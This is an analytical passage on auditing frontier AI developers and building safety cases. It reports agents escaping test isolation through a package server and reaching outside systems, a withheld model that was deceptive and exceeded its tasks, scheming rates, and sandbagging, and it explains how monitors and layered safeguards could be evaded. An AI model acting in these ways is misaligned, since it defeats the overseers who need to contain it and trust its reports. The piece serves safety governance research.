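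This is why the method appeals to a regulator without a complete list of failures. The method would also have caught the Nimrod's independent adviser, who approved reports without reading them.

Auditors could check a random sample of contributions. If staff failed to understand 10% of all contributions, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one they didn't understand (1 − 0.9³⁰). If the share were 1%, the chance would fall to 26%. The method therefore detects a general decline in understanding better than an isolated lapse, and Bodkin and colleagues present it mainly as a guard against such a decline.

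Their evidence is more about the problem than the remedy. In leading open-source AI projects, they found that the amount of code had grown while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. This could mean that reviewers read less carefully or that the code was cleaner. They also expect people who know they may have to explain their work to check it better, which fits earlier experiments on accountability. It is not yet known whether teams that pass such audits have fewer failures.

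Bodkin and colleagues also deliberately limit their proposal. Staff don't have to explain why the model behaves as it does beyond what the industry generally understands, because nobody can. A team could give perfect answers about its code and training data and still be unable to predict that a model would apply for a visa. Comprehension audits can usefully show that the people in charge know what they built, but they don't cover the least predictable part of the system.

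### Too few tests, too few auditors

These proposals all depend on auditors having good tests. Some hazards have reasonably clear ones, such as checking whether a model can break into a practice computer. No equally clear test exists for whether people could lose control of a model or how far it could manipulate a population. Without a test, auditors may check procedures instead, as the accounting firms did with online platforms.

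Qualified people are also scarce, and the Code's exception for companies that can't find an evaluator suggests that its drafters expected this. If an audit of one company took ten specialists four months, auditing six companies a year would take 240 person-months, or only 20 people working full time. But it is hard to find 20 people who understand frontier models and neither work for a developer nor hope to. The companies that signed the accord had four weeks' notice of the deadline, and they may all be calling the same few organisations.

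Auditors' lack of independence is the most serious of these problems. Under the accord, the company hires its own auditor, and the Gujarat trial showed that this arrangement can badly distort what auditors report. The EU's Code is better because it defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial dependence on the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between audit work and the industry, and use standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

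A government could do the audits itself, which would remove the commercial pressure but might add political pressure. The US government's AI safety centre is a division of the Commerce Department. Officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which has raised concerns about the centre's independence. An administration that wants American companies to beat foreign competitors could be as reluctant to hear bad audit results as the companies are.

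### Whether practice would improve the audits

Supporters of early audits reply that no field began with good standards. Brundage and colleagues call the obstacles "substantial but not unprecedented" and point out that companies already share confidential information with financial auditors and potential buyers under careful conditions.

The history of financial auditing supports audit rules for AI developers. In 1938 it emerged that McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, had reported about $19 million of stock and customers' debts that did not exist. Its auditors had approved the accounts without visiting the warehouses, because auditing standards did not require it. The next year the profession told auditors to watch companies count their stock and to ask customers whether they owed the money. After the Enron and WorldCom frauds, Congress set up a public board in 2002 to inspect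 auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI.

If legislators had waited for perfect standards, financial auditors might never have discovered which checks were missing, which is a strong argument for starting AI audits now, even if they are weak. But accountants learned from frauds that cost investors money, and they had decades between the worst ones. A frontier developer may replace its model several times in a year, and some of the harms on the EU's list are too large to wait for them to happen before improving the audits.

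The McKesson case also changed the profession because it was public. Regulators held hearings, and every auditor in the country could read how the fraud had worked. Under the accord, however, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. The six companies have agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, and they could use those meetings to share what their auditors find. If they don't, and no law makes them publish the findings, an auditor who discovers a new way for a model to escape one company's test environment may be unable to warn the other five.

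## Safety cases for frontier AI models

The audit rules for frontier developers do not settle how much evidence a company needs before it trains or releases a model. Several developers have begun to address this question with safety cases, which British offshore operators have had to write since the 1990s. An AI developer has to write its safety case about a model that nobody designed in detail and that may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, whereas an offshore operator can state its platform's purpose and its engineers can read the design.

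### From research proposal to company policy

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, proposed in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The UK government's AI institute took up the idea the same year. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* by the institute's researchers Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describes a simple procedure in which the writer of a case sends it to a red team. The red team attacks the case and either returns it with criticisms or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also return it. Nobody seriously challenged the Nimrod's safety case in this way. Buhl and colleagues add that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system, because nobody knows how to make a robust argument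 that one is safe.

Developers have adopted parts of the idea anyway. Anthropic required itself to write an "affirmative case" once its models passed a set level of ability at AI research. The case had to identify the main risks from a model with goals its developer did not intend and explain how the company had reduced them. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has called for it to publish Risk Reports on all its deployed models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes sections on choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a pilot report in 2025 and agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, though it disputed parts of the argument. Anthropic still makes the final decision, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company promises to make a good argument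 but judges for itself whether the argument is good.

OpenAI took up safety cases later, after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and feedback. Ideally these documents would amount to safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's safeguards at each stage of a model's development and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

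Each review covers both the model and its safeguards, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). An internal advisory group may check the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. Outside testers examine the most capable models before release. The research groups METR and Redwood Research also wrote their own reports on the July break-in. But OpenAI does not appear to have published a complete safety case that an outsider could check.

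### An argument that a model cannot do the harm

The simplest safety case for a model is an inability argument, in which the developer tries to show that the model could not cause a particular kind of harm even without safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presents one for cyberattacks. The table follows the paper's steps, using invented numbers.

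| Step | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk | The claims below |
| Threat model | The model can't help a technical non-expert find flaws in a power grid's software as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could | Research on attackers; expert advice |
| Proxy tasks | A person with an apprentice's skill would solve about 40 of 100 practice puzzles | Apprentices' scores on the same puzzles |
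| Test results | Non-experts using the model solve 18 | Test records; independent review |
| Real use | The tests brought out the model's full ability, so real attackers will do no better with it | Records of attempts with better prompts, tools and extra training |

In each puzzle, the player has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters, so a computer can mark the answer.

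To support the top claim, Goemans and colleagues divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Together these cover every possible attack by definition, but the developer can test the model only on conventional attacks. For novel ones, the developer promises to watch for them after release, revise the safety case and take the model offline if necessary. This plan assumes that a new kind of attack would do its damage slowly enough for someone to notice and respond, and that the developer would be willing to shut down its own product. Goemans and colleagues list both assumptions as possible weaknesses and point out that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

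A threat model combines an attacker, a method and a target. Four kinds of attacker, five methods and three kinds of target would give 60 combinations, so the developer concentrates on the easiest attacks. If the model can't help with those, it is unlikely to help with harder ones. This reasoning works well for people, who usually learn easy things first. But a model might fail at an ordinary break-in and still be able to search millions of lines of code overnight for one rare kind of mistake. If nobody knew about that ability, the developer could wrongly conclude from accurate test results that the model was unlikely to help with harder attacks.

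The puzzles are useful only if people who do badly on them would also do badly in a real attack. Real attackers may use methods that the puzzles don't test. For example, the Gemini model that entered three companies' systems in 2026 guessed login details, an ability that a test of finding software flaws might not measure. The developer also has a commercial reason to choose puzzles that its model fails. The apprentices' scores may be misleading too, because volunteers in a study are less motivated than criminals.

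The system solved 18 of 100 puzzles, so its true success rate on puzzles of this kind is probably between 11% and 27%, well below the apprentices' 40%. That range accounts only for chance, so it is reassuring only if the test ran as its designers intended. 日本時事新聞 reports that in OpenAI's July evaluation, agents that were supposed to work separately left messages for one another on an internal server for software packages, and used the same server to reach the internet. A score from such a test would not show what one agent could do alone, and an evaluator who had never considered that agents might exchange messages through a package server would have had no reason to doubt it.

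The last step, from test results to real use, depends on how hard the testers tried. Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving the prompts, tools and extra training until more effort brings little gain, but a customer may still find a better way to use the model later. The model could also do badly on the tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Training it on worked solutions should bring out a hidden ability, but this may fail if the solutions are poor or don't suit the way the model works.

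Goemans and colleagues assume that lack of effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons for a misleadingly low score, and that they have considered every relevant feature of the puzzles. They mark both assumptions as unsupported. They call uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge" for frontier AI safety cases. This seems right, because most of the evidence in the table is about what the developer tested, and a failure that nobody listed would fall outside those tests.

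### When the model can do the harm

The inability argument no longer works once a model is capable enough to cause the harm in question. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported on 1 September 2026 that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Testing such a model on more puzzles would only confirm that it is dangerous, so the developer has to argue either that its safeguards will prevent the harm or that the model will not cause it even when it could.

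A safety case that relies on safeguards must account for everyone who might try to get around them. Suppose a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests, and an attacker sends 300 different ones. If each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the attacker has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company closes an account after five blocked requests, the chance for each account falls to about 5%, but someone with 60 accounts can still make 300 attempts. The safety case therefore needs evidence that the company can link accounts controlled by the same person. OpenAI's investigators look for such links after a model is released.

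OpenAI relies on four layers of protection: training the model to behave well, limits on what it can access, filters that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. If each layer missed one dangerous action in ten, and they failed independently, all four would miss one in 10,000. But if a model learned a way nobody had listed to make harmful actions look routine, it might use the same method to get past its behaviour tests, the filters and the monitor. Only the access limits would then remain, and they would miss one dangerous action in ten.

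Arguing from the model's dispositions is harder still. To show that a model can't do something, testers push it as far as they can and see where it stops, but to show that it won't, they have to predict its choices in situations nobody has described. In the November account, OpenAI accepted that it cannot yet rely on alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developer intends) alone to prevent harm. During research it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. But when staff start using a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so OpenAI has to depend more on the model behaving well.

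Before letting staff use a new model, OpenAI tests it for particular failures, such as getting around security limits, and replays records of real coding work to see how it acts. The replays are more useful for finding unlisted failures because nobody has to choose the failure in advance. But they can't show what the model would do with access it has never had.

### The critique from safety engineers

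In March 2026, Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York argued in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers had borrowed the form of the safety case without much of the engineering behind it. Supporters of safety cases for AI point out that aircraft makers and nuclear plants use safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that this is a good reason only if AI developers also adopt those industries' methods.

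Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases start too late. Engineers make a jet engine safe through decisions during its design, and test it against bird strikes as one check among many. AI safety cases mostly start with a finished model, which the developer argues is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues warn that this can lead to "paper safety", in which a company writes a document to approve a decision it has already made. The Nimrod team, which believed the aircraft was "safe anyway", did much the same.

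They also want developers to use two ordinary tools of safety engineering. One is a hazard log, which lists known hazards and the action each one needs. For the July break-in, an entry might have read: "Test agents can write to a shared package server. Action: remove write access. Owner: head of research systems. Status: open." Developers already publish much of the information needed for a log in test results and system cards. A log doesn't make anyone act, and the Nimrod's log listed the fire that destroyed the aircraft. But an outsider who reads a log can count the open entries and ask about them.

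The other tool is the derived safety requirement, which turns a general duty into something an engineer can check. For example, a developer could derive the rule "no machine that a test agent can write to may connect to the internet" from the duty "models under test must not reach outside systems". That rule might have blocked the route OpenAI's agents took, although it is easy to write in hindsight. Carmakers can start from an international standard, ISO 26262, but AI has no equivalent yet, so each developer would have to start from its own promises.

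One influential proposal for AI safety cases defines a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues also question whether a model trained towards the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the damage gets that large. The threshold matters for unlisted failures because small incidents are often the first sign of them. Offshore regulators count gas leaks even when nobody is hurt, but an AI developer that logged only possible catastrophes could ignore similarly minor incidents.

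### A safety case for the whole life of a model

Feakins and colleagues recommend starting the safety case when a developer begins to design a model, and keeping the case up to date until the developer retires the model. For each hazard, the developer first tries to remove it, then makes it less likely or less harmful, and records what remains. A named person must then either accept the remaining risk or pay for more work.

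If a model might help someone make a biological weapon, the developer could start by removing dangerous information from the training data. It can't find every relevant fact in so much data, so it also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds further safeguards. The safety case records each decision and the evidence for it. An auditor could then ask why the developer left certain papers in the data, which testing the finished model would not reveal.

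The remaining risk can be hard to judge. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, that cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that a developer might accept the remaining risk. OpenAI has run as many as 10,000 agents together on one mathematical problem, and if 1% of them schemed, that would be 100 agents. The rate comes from tests, so the real number could be much lower, or higher if the model recognised some of the tests and behaved better in them.

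Feakins and colleagues recognise that a small chance of an enormous disaster is difficult to weigh, and suggest applying the British rule that risks must be as low as reasonably practicable. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is 8,000 expected deaths. Applied literally, at the offshore figure of £6 million a life, the rule would require a developer to spend up to £48 billion to remove that risk. If the chance were one in a billion, the limit would be £48 million. No test can distinguish between those two probabilities, so the rule offers little help with the largest risks.

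The critique is persuasive about known hazards but slightly too harsh on the early AI work. Goemans and colleagues presented their template as one part of a safety case for deployment, and expected later cases to cover training too. OpenAI's September guidelines move in the direction the York researchers wanted by addressing training runs. The York researchers' method is less helpful for hazards that nobody has listed. Their examples are weapons knowledge and models that deceive their developers, two dangers AI researchers had discussed for years. They also concede that it is unclear which hazards belong in a frontier safety case, and they have not tested whether their method would help a developer find more hazards.

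Two months before the critique, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) started from the opposite concern, that traditional safety cases rely too heavily on fixed designs and known failures to suit AI models. It offers reusable templates for a safety case that is updated with each discovery. Software would link the claims to current test results, an assessor would check the case, and a shared registry would store approved versions.

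The links between claims and results would help when an unlisted failure turned up. In the hacking example, suppose a customer discovers that the model guesses passwords well. The developer could trace which claims depended on the puzzle scores and withdraw them the same day. With a registry, other developers could check whether their safety cases relied on the same assumption. But the software can't discover the password guessing. A developer might also fill in a template without thinking, as consultants did with military safety cases.

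Lee and colleagues also allow for comparisons where nobody knows the right answer. They apply their method to an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts. A department might argue that the system is no worse than its human panels, but nobody certified the panels. If the panels and the system both favoured bidders with polished English, the system would pass the comparison and the unfairness would continue.

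### Evidence that weakens as models improve

All of these arguments need evidence from testing or monitoring, and that evidence may become less reliable as models become more capable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Engineers can usually strengthen a weak safety case for an oil platform by collecting more of the same evidence. That kind of evidence may be less reliable for the next version of a model, because models, unlike a platform's valves, may get better at passing tests without becoming safer.

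Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a tendency to misbehave. If it does, the monitor has a 90% chance of catching it within a month. After a month without an alert, the chance that the model has the problem falls to about 1%. If the monitor would catch only 30% of such models, the chance falls only to about 7%. The monitoring report would look identical in both cases, so the safety case has to include evidence about the monitor as well as the model. OpenAI tests how easy its models are to monitor during training and before release, but a model that is good at hiding its intentions might also do well on that test.

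Stopping a model can take hours even after a monitor detects a problem. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in the network's settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI has since built a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and the work now stops automatically if the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. The automatic stop helps with a hazard OpenAI has already seen, but if a model does something that nobody has listed, a person may still have to decide whether it is dangerous before giving the order.

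Developers can rely less on monitoring if they limit what a model can reach. OpenAI now separates its training machines from the internet in several ways and has its strongest models try to break out. This isolation is the most reliable part of its approach, but the company gives it up when it lets staff and customers use a model for real work.

### What a weak safety case can justify

Some AI safety researchers doubt that any safety case written today could justify very high confidence in a powerful model. Safety engineers usually work on complicated machines whose parts they can understand and test, whereas an AI developer has a single part that it doesn't understand. The developer must also allow for users, and perhaps the model itself, working against the safeguards. Mistakes in the argument may also be more likely than the accident it is meant to rule out. If a case depends on ten independent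 assumptions and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten hold is about 60%. If one failed, the model might still be safe, but the developer would no longer have shown it.

Feakins and colleagues also report an objection from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. This resembles Leveson's worry about confirmation bias, which is a serious danger when the company that wants to release a model also writes and judges the safety case.

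A safety case can be useful without proving that a model is safe. Goemans and colleagues wrote down their unsupported assumptions, so a critic can attack each one. A developer that publishes only test scores makes the same assumptions without stating them. Rejecting a case also takes much less evidence than accepting one. To approve the argument that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills, a reviewer has to believe every step, but she can reject it after finding one puzzle that the model solved by an unexpected route. One drilling rig similarly left the British market because its safety case was weak.

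OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra may look like a similar refusal. The company had planned an October 2026 release, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised tasks and one of reporting what it had done.

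OpenAI deserves some credit for giving up a product it had expected to sell within weeks. The decision shows that tests can still find serious problems in a very capable model. But on the same day OpenAI said it was still building towards safety cases, and the reports mention poor test results, not a safety case that a reviewer rejected. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision. An outsider can't tell how far short the model fell, or whether its predecessor was safe enough to serve as the comparison.

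OpenAI also had tests for both of the problems it reported, so both had already been listed as possible failures. It would be harder for a developer to withhold a model that had passed every test, on the grounds that it could not show it had searched widely enough for other failures. No frontier developer appears to have reported doing that.
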